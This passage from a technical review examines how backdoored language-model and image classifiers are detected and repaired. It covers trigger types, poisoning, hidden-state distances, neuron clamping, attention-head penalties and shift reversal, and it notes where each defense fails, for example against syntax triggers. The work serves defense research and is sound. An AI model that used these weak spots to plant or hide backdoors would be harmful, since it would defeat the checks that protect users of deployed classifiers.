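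DUP standardizes both scores and combines them, with 90% of the weight on the distance and 10% on SS. It flags texts whose combined score is above a threshold. Half of the clean set is reserved for setting this threshold, which is chosen so that 5% of the texts in that half would be flagged. DUP then retrains the model on the flagged texts.

#### What each part contributes

Hu and colleagues tested variants of the detector on SST-2 with BERT, BART (a model of similar size that can also generate text) and a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the four kinds of trigger, and includes their rerun of DAN.

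| Detector | BERT | BART | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 76.5 | 84.5 | 67.5 |
| DUP, first half of the layers | 79.0 | 66.3 | 76.7 |
| DUP, second half of the layers | 92.2 | 93.5 | 96.1 |
| DUP, all layers | 90.2 | 87.3 | 90.6 |
| DUP, three chosen layers | 94.6 | 98.8 | 96.2 |
| DUP, three chosen layers, distance only | 94.3 | 95.4 | 96.3 |

Choosing three layers gave the best result in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and trigger. The exception was syntax triggers on LLaMA, where the second half of the layers reached 98.9% and the three chosen layers reached 92.9%.

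In the AAAI version of their paper, Hu and colleagues attribute DUP's advantage over DAN to its choice of layers, but their results suggest that layer choice explains less than half of it. Across the three models, DAN averages 76% and DUP 97%. DUP still averages 89% when it uses all the layers, as DAN does, so about 13 of the 20 points must come from other differences, including shrinkage, the single centroid, averaging instead of taking the maximum, and the SS score. The ablations don't separate the effects of the first three.

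SS contributes little in most cases. Adding it improved the AUROC in 10 of the 12 combinations, but nearly all of the average gain came from rare-word triggers on BART, where the AUROC rose from 85.7% to 99.3%. In the other 11 combinations, the average gain was about 0.1 points. SS has only a tenth of the weight, so its values for triggered texts on BART must have been very unusual to have this effect. SS may be useful mainly when the distance occasionally fails.

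Hu and colleagues also varied the number of layers from one to seven and the distance's weight from 50% to 100%. Three layers and a 90% weight performed best or close to it in most cases, while lower weights often made detection worse. They compared these settings by their AUROC on triggered SST-2 texts. A defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't make this comparison, so the SST-2 results for the chosen settings are somewhat optimistic.

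Detection remained competitive with as few as 200 clean texts, which would leave only 100 for calculating the score if they were split in half as usual. An ordinary covariance matrix would be useless with so few texts, so this result is good evidence that shrinkage makes distances practical with a small clean set.

### Counting neurons with NAS

NAS avoids the covariance matrix. Yi and colleagues calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each neuron's value over the clean set. For a new text, NAS is the share of neurons whose values a satisfy

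μ − kσ ≤ a ≤ μ + kσ

The detector uses k = 3, following the three-sigma rule, under which 99.7% of values from a bell curve lie within three standard deviations of the mean. It flags a text as suspicious when its NAS falls below a threshold set on clean texts.

In the two-feature example, the first feature has an overall mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2, so its interval runs from −6.7 to 6.7. The second feature's interval runs from −1.5 to 1.5. The triggered review at (−2, 4) falls inside the first interval but outside the second, so its NAS is 50%. Nearly every clean review would score 100%.

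The choice of k involves a trade-off. If each neuron's values followed a bell curve, about 420 of BERT's 9,216 neurons would lie outside the interval for an ordinary clean text at k = 2, compared with 25 at k = 3. Random variation in the larger count can hide the neurons that the trigger has shifted. At k = 5, almost no neurons would lie outside the interval for a clean text, but neither would a neuron that the trigger had moved by four standard deviations.

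### Are distances unreliable in high dimensions?

Counting neurons might also avoid a possible weakness of distances, which add up deviations in every direction. With hundreds of directions, ordinary variation can hide a large deviation in one of them. For 768 independent, normally distributed features, a clean text's squared distance averages 768, with a standard deviation of 39. A trigger that puts one feature five standard deviations from its mean adds about 24, well within the normal range. In a layer with only two features, where clean texts average 2, the same change would be obvious.

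But a count can hide this change too. About two of the 768 features in a clean text would normally be outside their three-sigma intervals, so a third would hardly stand out. Whether a distance or a count works better depends on how the trigger changes the hidden state:

- If the trigger puts 20 features 3.5 standard deviations from their means, the count rises by about 14 times its normal variation. The squared distance rises by only about six times its own.
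- If the trigger puts one feature 20 standard deviations from its mean, the squared distance rises by about ten times its normal variation. The count rises by less than one.

Counting the neurons outside their intervals suits triggers that shift many neurons moderately, because a neuron just outside its interval counts the same as one far outside. These figures assume that features are independent. Real neurons are correlated, but the difference between the two methods remains.

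DUP's distance-only results are the best evidence that high dimensionality alone doesn't make distances fail. Hu and colleagues used a distance in the same 768-dimensional space as DAN, without the SS score, and reached an AUROC of 99.90% for rare-word triggers on BERT and 99.97% for sentence triggers. NAS scored 99.14% and 99.45% in their tests. Over the same 12 combinations as before, the distance averaged 95% and NAS 91%. Part of this four-point advantage may be due to tuning, because Hu and colleagues had adjusted their own detector on SST-2 but ran NAS with its usual k = 3. Even so, DAN's poor results in their tests more likely come from how it estimates and combines its distances than from the number of dimensions.

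NAS clearly needs less clean data than a method that estimates a covariance matrix. For each layer, it estimates 768 means and 768 standard deviations, while a covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries. With 800 clean texts, each standard deviation would typically be within about 3% of its true value.

A drawback of NAS is that it ignores how neurons vary together. Suppose two neurons each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.95, so they almost always rise and fall together. A trigger that sets one to 2 and the other to −2 leaves both inside their intervals, so NAS stays at 100%. But the squared Mahalanobis distance is 160, compared with an average of 2 for clean texts.

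## How is a suspicious hidden state moved back toward clean values?

BadActs clamps hidden states only for texts that its detector, NAS, has flagged. It replaces every value outside a learned interval with the nearest end of that interval. Of the text methods described here, only BadActs both targets backdoors and repairs one input at a time. The others either move hidden states to counter a different attack or counter backdoors by retraining the model.

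### Clamping

Yi and colleagues give every neuron in every layer its own lower bound l and upper bound u, so BERT's 9,216 neurons need 18,432 bounds. For a flagged text, BadActs replaces each neuron's value a with

a′ = min(max(a, l), u)

The inner part raises any value below l to l, and the outer part lowers any value above u to u. With an interval from −1 to 1, a value of 4 becomes 1, −3 becomes −1, and 0.4 stays the same.

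In the two-feature example from the previous section, a triggered negative review was at (−2, 4). If the learned intervals run from −4 to 4 for the first feature and from −1 to 1 for the second, clamping moves the review to (−2, 1), at the edge of the clean range. The review's squared Mahalanobis distance falls from 64 to 4, compared with an average of 2 for clean reviews.

BadActs clamps the values at every layer, and each layer takes the previous layer's clamped values as input. Clamping a single layer would probably not be enough, because the trigger word is still in the text and later layers could carry its influence into the CLS vector again.

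The defender can't know the true class of a triggered text, so all classes have to share the same intervals. Each interval must therefore be wide enough to cover the clean values of every class. In the example, clean negative reviews center on −2 in the first feature and clean positive reviews on 2. If a trigger moved a negative review from −2 to 2 in that feature, clamping would not change the new value.

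NAS doesn't change the model's weights. Text that it doesn't flag goes through the original network, so the backdoor still works on any triggered text that the detector misses.

### How BadActs learns the intervals

A defender could simply take each neuron's lowest and highest values on the clean set. Yi and colleagues instead look for the narrowest intervals that keep accuracy on the clean set above a required minimum. Accuracy is awkward to optimize directly, because it changes only when some text's label flips. They therefore minimize a loss based on the class scores before softmax, which papers call logits. In simplified notation, it is

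L(l, u) = average over clean texts x of ‖s′(x) − s(x)‖² + λ‖u − l‖

- s(x) holds the original model's scores for text x, one per class.
- s′(x) holds the scores for the same text when the model clamps every layer.
- ‖u − l‖ measures the overall width of the intervals.
- λ sets how much narrow intervals are worth compared with undisturbed scores. Yi and colleagues also use the letter λ for the NAS threshold, which is a separate number.

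The first term is stricter than the accuracy requirement. If clamping lowers the score for "positive" from 6 to 4, the loss rises even if the predicted label stays the same. The term compares the model's scores with and without clamping, so only the accuracy check needs the clean texts' true labels.

The optimization adjusts the bounds and leaves the weights fixed. It starts with wide intervals that clamp almost nothing, so at first only the width term has an effect, and it tightens the bounds. When the bounds begin to cut off clean values that matter, the scores change and the first term counteracts the tightening. Starting with narrow intervals would distort many clean hidden states at once, and the optimization would then have to undo that distortion.

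A single neuron shows where the bounds settle. Suppose 20% of clean texts have a value of 2 on this neuron and none of the others exceed 1. Each unit of the neuron's value adds w to one class's score. If the width term is simply λu, the loss for an upper bound between 1 and 2 is

0.2w²(2 − u)² + λu

With λ = 0.2 and w = 1, the best upper bound is 1.5. It rises to 1.875 when w = 2, because cutting off the same values distorts the scores more. If w were zero, nothing would stop the interval from shrinking.

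The repair intervals therefore differ from the three-sigma intervals that NAS uses for detection. The NAS intervals depend only on how much a neuron varies on clean texts, while the learned intervals also reflect how much the clean predictions depend on that variation. The repair should work well against a backdoor that acts through neurons the ordinary task hardly uses, because those neurons get tight intervals. It should work less well when a neuron carries both the trigger and the meaning of ordinary texts, because that neuron keeps a wide interval.

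#### Which texts get clamped

Yi and colleagues allow a 20% false rejection rate, so about one in five clean texts also goes through the clamped network. Most of these should keep their labels, because the first term of the loss has trained the bounds to leave clean scores nearly unchanged. The other four-fifths go through the original network, so their scores don't change.

### Projecting onto clean directions

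Clamping handles each neuron separately, so, like NAS, it misses values that are normal individually but abnormal in combination. For example, it would change neither of the two strongly correlated neurons from the end of the previous section, which the trigger set to 2 and −2.

Projection can correct the pair (2, −2). Clean texts vary almost entirely along the direction in which both neurons rise and fall together, and this pair has no component in that direction. Projecting onto that direction therefore moves the state to (0, 0), the clean average.

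Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Subspace Defense*, use projection in BERT classifiers, but against adversarial word changes. In this kind of attack the model has no backdoor. The attacker takes one particular text and keeps replacing words, usually with synonyms, until the model mislabels it. The basic projection is

h′ = c + VVᵀ(h − c)

where h is the last-layer hidden state, c is the average of the clean hidden states, and the columns of V are the p directions in which clean states vary most. Vᵀ reduces the centered state to p coordinates, and V turns these back into a vector of 768 numbers. Whatever lay outside the p directions is gone.

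Zheng and colleagues chose this move after comparing SST-2 test texts with their attacked versions. The clean states and the changes caused by the attack were each concentrated in a few directions, with little overlap between the two sets. Attacked states also had larger values on average, with extreme values in some dimensions. Projecting states onto just two clean directions removed most of that excess, and accuracy stayed high. The high accuracy is not very surprising, since a two-label classifier determines the label from a single direction.

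#### The learned version

With V fixed in advance, projection changes only the state of the input. The full method instead learns the projection while it trains the classifier, so it changes the model. It has no detector and applies the projection to every text. Two linear layers do the work:

r = W₁h + b₁

h′ = W₂r + b₂

The vector r has far fewer than 768 numbers, and 5 to 10 worked best. The training loss is

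L = L(adv) + ‖h − h′‖² + λ · HSIC(h′, h − h′)

L(adv) is the ordinary classification error on inputs that the training procedure perturbs to make the model fail. The second term keeps the rebuilt state close to the original, so the projection preserves what most clean texts have in common. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other and is zero only when they are independent. Here it penalizes dependence between the part of the state the model keeps and the part it discards, which makes it harder for traces of an attack to remain in the kept part.

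Zheng and colleagues removed one component at a time and attacked each resulting version with TextFooler, a standard synonym-swapping attack. The table gives the percentage of texts that the model still classified correctly under attack. IMDB is a collection of long film reviews.

| Version | IMDB | AG's News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.3 | 14.7 | 6.1 |
| Full method | 78.6 | 49.3 | 46.3 |
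| Without projection | 34.7 | 33.2 | 29.4 |
| Without the independence term | 41.3 | 37.3 | 26.5 |
| Without adversarial training | 45.5 | 41.0 | 36.4 |

The full method's figure on SST-2 is 43.6 in the ablation but 46.3 in the main results, probably because someone swapped two digits. Clean accuracy stayed within a point of ordinary fine-tuning on all three datasets.

In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, adding the projection without the independence term gained about 7 points on IMDB and 4 on AG's News, but lost 3 on SST-2. Compressing the state evidently did little until the training also controlled what stayed in the compressed part. These results seem to contradict Zheng and colleagues' explanation, which credits the improvement mainly to the projection.

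Adding a nonlinear step to the two layers lowered accuracy under attack on SST-2 at every size tested, for example from 28.8% to 18.4% with 10 dimensions. The paper's explanation is that a nonlinear layer breaks the flat structure of the clean subspace, so attack traces can survive even in a few dimensions.

None of these experiments involved a backdoored model, and projection may not repair one. The directions in which clean texts vary most almost certainly include the one that separates the labels, so if a trigger has already shifted the last hidden state along that direction, projection will not remove the shift.

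### Moving along a learned clean region

Boxes and flat subspaces describe only roughly where clean states lie, because both can include empty areas, such as the space between two classes. In *Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification*, Dang and Ma (2025) try to learn the shape of the clean region, which they treat as a manifold (a curved, lower-dimensional surface inside the 768-dimensional space). Their method, MC2F, also targets adversarial word changes. They cite an earlier text defense with a similar aim, *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2022).

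Dang and Ma first checked that attacked texts leave the clean region. For SST-2 texts attacked with TextFooler, a measure of how much two distributions differ was 0.0025 between clean and attacked states, compared with 0.0007 between two random halves of one clean class. The space around attacked states was also more complex, with an average estimated local dimension of 28.2, compared with 23.7 for clean states. These group differences don't show how many individual attacked texts a detector could identify.

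#### Scoring the state

MC2F scores a state by how probable it would be for a clean text. It learns a flow, which starts with points drawn from a normal distribution and carries them along a velocity field v until they are distributed like clean hidden states:

dz/dt = v(z, t)

To score a new state z, MC2F runs the flow backward to the starting point z₀ and calculates

log p(z) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫ div v dt

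Here p₀ is the normal density at the starting point. The divergence, div v, measures how fast the flow spreads neighboring points apart, which lowers the density. MC2F treats the state as adversarial if log p(z) is below a threshold τ.

#### Finding the shortest way back

MC2F then looks for a path γ from the suspicious state to a point that is probable enough. Among all such paths, it chooses the one with the lowest energy:

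E(γ) = ∫₀¹ γ′(t)ᵀ G(γ(t)) γ′(t) dt

The path starts at the suspicious state when t = 0 and ends at the corrected state when t = 1, and γ′(t) gives its direction and speed. The matrix G sets the penalty for moving in each direction. MC2F learns G as a weighted mixture of several small networks, so that the penalties, and therefore the geometry, can differ across the space.

If G were the inverse covariance matrix everywhere, the best path would be a straight line, and its energy would be the squared Mahalanobis distance between its ends. In the two-feature example, suppose the clean region ends at a squared distance of 4 from the centroid. The triggered review at (−2, 4) would then move straight down to (−2, 1), the same point that clamping reached, at an energy of 3²/0.25 = 36. The two methods would differ where the clean region is slanted, curved or in separate pieces.

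The solver breaks the path into waypoints and adjusts them by gradient descent, adding a penalty if the last waypoint's probability is still below τ. It repeats this for every flagged text, whereas clamping needs only two comparisons per neuron.

#### What the training needs

The training loss has three parts:

L = L(likelihood) + 0.8 · L(topology) + 0.05 · L(output)

The likelihood term fits the flow to clean states. The topology term keeps the flow from tearing the clean region apart or joining pieces that should be separate. The output term compares the classifier's probabilities for a clean text, p, with those for the same text after an attack and a correction, q:

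L(output) = 2 arccos(Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

The sum runs over the classes. The term is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.

The output term makes MC2F hard to use on backdoors, because it needs attacked versions of the training texts. A defender can generate synonym attacks, but can't generate backdoored texts without knowing the trigger. However, the output term matters least. On AG's News under TextFooler, the full method classified 53.8% of texts correctly, compared with 48.6% without the output term, 32.9% without the topology term, and 32.6% without the likelihood term. The last figure is hard to explain, because it is still more than twice the undefended model's 14.7%, even though nothing else in the training fits the detector to the density of clean text.

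MC2F keeps the classifier fixed and changes only the hidden states it flags. On SST-2, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.1% to 52.6% and left clean accuracy unchanged at 92.71%. Dang and Ma list 46.3% for Subspace Defense under the same attack. Their SST-2 results for that method match those of Zheng and colleagues to within rounding, so they probably copied the numbers instead of running the method on their own models. MC2F's six-point lead is therefore only approximate.

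### Reweighting

A defense can also scale suspicious components down instead of cutting them off:

a′ = m · a, with m between 0 and 1

The small added layer in *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* does something like this for image models. The text methods apply the idea to attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Each BERT layer has 12 attention heads, and each head computes the CLS token's new information as a weighted average:

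output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

Here vⱼ is a vector computed from token j, and the weights α add up to 1. A trigger with a weight of 0.9 determines nearly all of the output, so lowering its weight also changes the hidden state.

#### Penalizing concentrated attention

In *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024) found this concentration of attention in a BERT model with a rare-word backdoor. In five of the last layer's 12 heads, the trigger "bb" received more than 90% of the CLS token's attention. On clean texts, the same heads usually spread their attention quite evenly.

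The PURE defense uses this pattern to find suspicious heads without knowing the trigger. It fine-tunes the model on clean data and measures how unevenly each head distributes the CLS token's attention on clean texts. It then removes heads one by one, starting with those that spread attention most evenly, until validation accuracy drops below 85%. This removes many of the affected heads but misses any that also distribute attention unevenly on clean texts.

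PURE then fine-tunes the original model without those heads, using a loss that discourages concentrated attention:

L = classification error + μ Σ λₗ ‖αₗₕ‖

The sum runs over all remaining heads h in all layers l, and αₗₕ is the vector of the head's attention weights for the CLS token. For a text of four tokens, equal weights of 0.25 give this vector a length of 0.5, the lowest possible. If one token gets 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the length is about 0.97. The factor λₗ makes the penalty heavier in layers whose heads spread attention more evenly on clean texts, and μ sets the penalty's overall strength.

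The table gives attack success on SST-2 in percent. The second column lists the data the attacker used to plant the backdoor before the victim fine-tuned the model on clean SST-2 reviews.

| Attack | Attacker's data | Fine-tuning only | Head removal | Penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | SST-2 | 100.00 | 46.45 | 14.25 | 14.63 |
| Layerwise | IMDB | 98.27 | 21.07 | 83.55 | 14.57 |
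| Layerwise | SST-2 | 100.00 | 97.76 | 100.00 | 71.07 |
| Syntax | SST-2 | 41.73 | 35.56 | 40.05 | 34.53 |

The penalty accounts for all of the defense's effect on the plain rare-word attack. Defending against the layerwise attack takes both steps, and even then the attack still mostly works if the attacker had the victim's own dataset. Head removal also gave inconsistent results, and its 46.45% is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 26 points.

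PURE barely helps against syntax triggers. A rewritten sentence has no single word that draws most of the attention, so PURE has less concentrated attention to penalize. An inserted sentence might cause a similar problem by spreading attention over several words, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test one.

#### Aligning suspicious heads with safe ones

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, look for a different sign. When a trigger is present, many heads attend to the text in almost the same way. They give each head a safety score:

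S = 1 − [α · similarity + (1 − α) · importance]

Similarity is the highest cosine similarity between a head's attention pattern and any other head's. Importance measures how strongly the head's output affects the classification error, scaled so that the most important head scores 1. A head gets a very low score only if it is both similar to another head and important, which protects harmless heads that merely resemble each other. Heads that score below a threshold τ, set to at most 0.5, are suspicious, and heads that score above 1 − τ are safe. The rest belong to neither group.

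The defense then trains the suspicious heads to behave like the average safe head on the same text:

L(align) = Σ ‖Aₕ(x) − A(safe)(x)‖²

Aₕ(x) is the table of attention weights for text x in suspicious head h, A(safe)(x) is the average of the safe heads' tables, and the sum runs over the suspicious heads. The safe heads stay fixed during this step. Afterward, the defense fine-tunes the whole model on a few clean texts, with a learning rate 40 times as high for safe heads as for suspicious ones, to make the backdoor less likely to return.

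Jin and colleagues tested the two steps separately. These are their results for BERT on SST-2, in percent:

| Version | Rare word: clean accuracy | Rare word: attack success | Syntax: clean accuracy | Syntax: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 92.65 | 99.67 | 89.33 | 94.16 |
| Alignment only | 83.39 | 18.36 | 81.06 | 14.96 |
| Fine-tuning only | 92.39 | 53.37 | 90.19 | 67.34 |
| Both | 91.09 | 11.23 | 90.03 | 15.66 |

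Alignment removes most of the backdoor but lowers clean accuracy by eight or nine points. The suspicious heads evidently also helped classify clean text, and aligning them with an average erased that contribution. Fine-tuning recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy. A method that repairs one input at a time has no fine-tuning step, so any useful information it removes is lost for that text.

In the deployment that Jin and colleagues describe, a single suspicious text triggers the defense, which uses that text to identify the heads to correct. Unlike input repair, this correction updates the model's weights, as PURE does, so a false alarm would also affect later texts.

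### Moving a state to a class centroid

The most obvious move would be toward the centroid of a class:

h′ = h + t(c − h), with t between 0 and 1

With t = 0.75 and the negative centroid at (−2, 0), the triggered review at (−2, 4) would again land at (−2, 1). Chen and colleagues' DAN already computes centroids, but only to reject inputs, and Hu and colleagues' DUP uses them only to choose texts for retraining. No published text defense appears to move a suspicious state to a class centroid. The nearest equivalents are image-model defenses that estimate the trigger and then shift the means and variances of the affected neurons back to clean values.

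One likely reason is that the defender would have to choose the class first. A full move (t = 1) in the last layer gives every text the hidden state of a typical member of the chosen class, so the choice alone decides the label. If the defender chose the class with the nearest centroid, the result would be the same as labeling the text by its nearest centroid, and a trigger that had moved the state closer to the target class would still succeed. After a full move in an earlier layer, the remaining layers could still use the text's other tokens, but the move would erase whatever distinguished this text from others in its class.

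## When does moving a hidden state restore the original label?

A repair restores the original label only if the hidden state still contains evidence of the text's real class and the repair weakens the trigger's effect enough for that evidence to decide the label. Making the state look clean doesn't guarantee this, because the hidden states of texts that belong to the target class look clean too.

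### How far the repair has to go

In the two-feature example, the triggered negative review is at (−2, 4). The first feature, x₁, reflects sentiment. The second, x₂, has a standard deviation of only 0.5 in clean reviews. Suppose the classifier computes

positive score = x₁ + 1.5x₂

and labels a review positive when the score is above zero. Without the trigger, this review would be at (−2, 0) and score −2. The trigger raises its score to −2 + 6 = 4.

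The table shows what different repairs of x₂ would do. The last column gives the share of all triggered negative reviews that would regain their true label, assuming the trigger adds 4 to x₂ in each one and clean values follow bell curves.

| Repair | New state | Score | Label | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−2, 4) | 4 | positive | 0.1% |
| Clamp x₂ to 1.5 | (−2, 1.5) | 0.25 | positive | 40% |
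| Clamp x₂ to 1 | (−2, 1) | −0.5 | negative | 69% |
| Set x₂ to 0 | (−2, 0) | −2 | negative | 98% |

A bound of 1.5 is three standard deviations, the limit NAS uses. After this repair, NAS would detect nothing abnormal in the review, but the classifier would still label it positive. The bound has to be below 1.33 to correct this review's label, and below 0.67 for a milder review with x₁ = −1. Harsh reviews are easier to repair because they contain more evidence against the attacker's label.

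Setting x₂ to zero works best here because x₂ carries no information about sentiment in clean reviews. Real neurons often carry some useful information, which a defense would lose if it erased every neuron that a trigger might use.

Loose intervals are a bigger problem when the trigger shifts many neurons. Suppose it pushes n independent neurons past their upper bounds, and all of them affect the score equally. Clamping each neuron to k standard deviations above its clean mean still leaves their combined effect k√n standard deviations above its own clean mean. With k = 3 and 100 neurons, that is 30 standard deviations, even though every neuron is within its interval. This is a good reason for BadActs to search for the narrowest intervals that preserve clean predictions, although its intervals still have to cover every class.

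### When the trigger has already changed the sentiment feature

Tight intervals don't help once the network has used the trigger to rewrite the sentiment feature itself. Suppose the same review is at (1.5, 4) in a later layer, with the same centroids and scoring rule. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 76.25 to the negative centroid and 64.25 to the positive one, so the nearest clean class is now the attacker's target. The usual moves all fail:

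- Shifting the state to the nearest centroid gives (2, 0), with a score of 2.
- Clamping x₂ to 1 gives (1.5, 1), with a score of 3.
- Projecting the state onto x₁, the direction in which clean reviews vary most, gives (1.5, 0), with a score of 1.5.

An x₁ value of 1.5 is ordinary for a positive review, so comparing it with clean data can't show that it is wrong.

This convergence is clear in image models. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) poisoned 1% of the training data for a CIFAR-10 classifier and measured the features just before the final layer. The average clean image of each non-target class was 5.1 to 6.2 units from the target class's centroid, and adding the trigger reduced this to between 1.1 and 1.8 units. Genuine target-class images were typically about 2.2 units from their own centroid, so the triggered averages were well inside the target class. Granziol attributes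 this to training, which pulls the last-layer features of all examples with the same label toward one point, including the poisoned examples that have the target label.

The evidence for text is mixed. *IMBERT* (2023) plots the last-layer CLS vectors of a backdoored BERT model, and the poisoned texts fall in a region separate from every clean class. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' rare-word result at layer 12, but they could hardly distinguish triggered from clean texts at that layer under RIPPLES.

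Repair can fail even when triggered texts form a separate cluster. If the hidden states of triggered business and world stories have converged on the same point, any fixed move will give them the same label. This problem is less visible with only two labels, because a defender who knew the target label and was certain that a text contained a trigger could switch to the other label. AG's News is a stricter test because the repair has to recover which of the three other topics is correct.

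### Reversing the trigger's shift

The defender can still repair the review at (1.5, 4) if they know how the trigger shifts hidden states. If the trigger moves negative reviews by (3.5, 4) on average, subtracting that shift returns this one to (−2, 0). *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) develops a version of this idea for image models that corrects both the mean and the variance of each neuron's activation.

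#### The theorem

Their theory uses two classes with Gaussian inputs centered on μ and −μ, both with standard deviation σ in every direction. The trigger moves inputs from the source class (the one centered on −μ) by an average of ε and changes their standard deviation to σ_b. The network has one hidden layer, in which each neuron computes

a(x) = γ(w · x − m)/√v + β

Here w holds the neuron's weights, m and v are a mean and variance stored during training, and γ and β set the output's scale and position. For triggered inputs, the correction replaces m and v with

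m* = (σ_b/σ)m + (σ_b/σ − 1)(w · μ) + w · ε

v* = (σ_b/σ)²v

Each neuron's output then has the same mean and variance as it would for clean inputs from the source class. The paper prints v* without the square, which must be a misprint, because the variances match only when the square is included. If the trigger doesn't change the spread, v stays the same and m* = m + w · ε, so the correction subtracts the trigger's shift.

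Li and colleagues then consider partial corrections, which mix the old and new values of m and √v. The old values get weight α, so the correction is complete at α = 0 and absent at α = 1. They prove that the probability of recovering the source class falls steadily as α rises. At α = 0, this probability equals the classifier's accuracy on clean inputs from that class.

The proof assumes that the classifier is wrong less than half the time on each class, that the attack succeeds more than half the time, and that triggered inputs vary no more than clean ones (σ_b ≤ σ). These conditions are mild, and Granziol's triggered images did vary less than clean images of the same class. The proof also assumes Gaussian classes and a single linear hidden layer, which are much less realistic. The theorem covers only one source class, so it doesn't address the case where triggered inputs from several classes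 have converged.

A partial correction can also leave most labels wrong. In the first layer of the two-feature example, if a share α of the shift remains, the average triggered negative review has a score of −2 + 6α. Removing half of the shift restores the label for only 21% of these reviews. Removing three-quarters restores it for 66%, and removing all of the shift restores it for 95%, which is the classifier's accuracy on clean negative reviews.

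#### From the theorem to a defense

The defender needs triggered examples to measure the shift, so Li and colleagues first estimate the trigger. For each pair of classes, a detector searches for the smallest change that makes the model label clean images of one class as the other. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor and reveals its target class.

The defender adds the estimated trigger to clean images and compares the distribution of each neuron's values with and without it. The defender then adjusts the stored means and standard deviations throughout the network until the two distributions match as closely as possible. This changes fewer than 10,000 numbers and leaves the model's roughly 11 million trained weights unchanged.

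When the original model gives an input the suspected target label, the defense also runs the corrected version and uses its label if the two disagree. This test detects 92% to 99.7% of triggered CIFAR-10 images across six kinds of trigger, but it also flags 6% to 20% of genuine target-class images.

For those six triggers, attack success after repair was 0.3% to 2.3%, and 84% to 89% of triggered images received their true label. Two patterns that cover the whole image were harder to repair. The table gives percentages for five triggers with a single target class. The last column is 100 minus the sum of the previous two.

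| Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | True label after | Other wrong label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 95.7 | 1.4 | 88.4 | 10.3 |
| Faint chessboard | 96.9 | 1.3 | 87.9 | 10.9 |
| Slight warp | 91.5 | 0.4 | 85.3 | 14.3 |
| Blended cartoon | 97.3 | 12.8 | 62.5 | 24.7 |
| Wave pattern | 99.9 | 1.6 | 33.6 | 64.9 |

The model mislabels about 10% of clean images anyway, so the repair of the patch and chessboard triggers is nearly complete. For the wave pattern, the repair almost eliminated the attacker's label, but nearly two-thirds of the images ended up in a third class. The repair evidently moved them out of the target class without returning them to their original class.

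Li and colleagues' results also show that matching distributions more closely doesn't always restore more labels. They compared their method with Neural Cleanse, an older defense that retrains the model on correctly labeled images carrying the estimated trigger. For the patch trigger, Neural Cleanse left a smaller divergence between clean and triggered activations in the layer before the output (0.0045, compared with 0.0291), but it recovered fewer true labels (85.3%, compared with 88.4%). Li and colleagues attribute this to retraining on too little data, which lowered the model's accuracy on all images and so limited how many labels it could recover.

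### Which layer to repair

A trigger is easiest to reverse after it has become a consistent shift in the hidden states but before the network has discarded the evidence for the original class. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) tested this layer by layer in image models. They averaged the difference between the hidden states of 100 images with and without a known trigger at one layer, then subtracted that average from the states of other triggered images. The table gives the percentage of triggered CIFAR-10 images that received their true label after repair at each of five depths.

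| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 91.8 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 78.6 |
| Blended image | 93.6 | 93.0 | 90.2 | 78.8 | 67.6 | 50.6 |
| Slight warp | 91.2 | 13.3 | 7.3 | 89.7 | 87.4 | 60.0 |
| Different for each image | 91.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 22.4 | 88.1 |

A blended image adds nearly the same pixels to every picture, so its effect is already a stable shift at the first depth. By the last depth, subtracting the average shift recovers only half of the labels. When the attack instead generates a new trigger for each image, subtraction works better at the last depth, because early layers receive a different pattern every time and only the last depth represents them all in a similar way.

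Ahlers and colleagues conclude that repair works best at the earliest depth where the trigger causes a stable shift. This is often earlier than the best depth for detection, which Jebreel and colleagues found in the second half of the network.

Repair may also work better in the early layers of text models. *Setting the Trap* (2023) used poisoned data to train small classifiers on the hidden states of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The classifiers using states from layers 1 and 4 learned the poisoned examples within 300 training steps, while their errors on clean examples remained much higher. The lower layers already carried the trigger, but the meaning needed to classify ordinary text emerged only in higher layers.

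However, a defender without poisoned examples can't train such a classifier, and distances from clean text hardly reveal rare-word or sentence triggers in BERT's early layers. For these attacks, the useful layers probably begin around the middle of the network, where the trigger first looks abnormal, and end where the target class starts to dominate. Yi and colleagues clamp all layers together, so their results don't show where this range lies.

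### What a text defender lacks

Both image methods measure the trigger's shift directly. As Yi and colleagues explain, a text defender who doesn't know the trigger can't model the hidden states it produces or calculate how to move them back. Estimating the trigger is also harder for text. A defender can search for an image trigger by adjusting pixels in tiny steps and keeping the changes that increase the target class's score, but a search over text has to replace whole words. Style and syntax triggers have no fixed pattern that a defender could add to clean texts.

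A possible substitute is to compare the average hidden state of inputs that a detector has flagged with the average for clean inputs. Ahlers and colleagues use this comparison in the deployed version of their defense, together with a second estimate from blurred and recolored copies of the flagged images. After ten triggered images, this version recovered 64% of true labels for the blended trigger, compared with 93% when they knew the trigger and chose the best layer.

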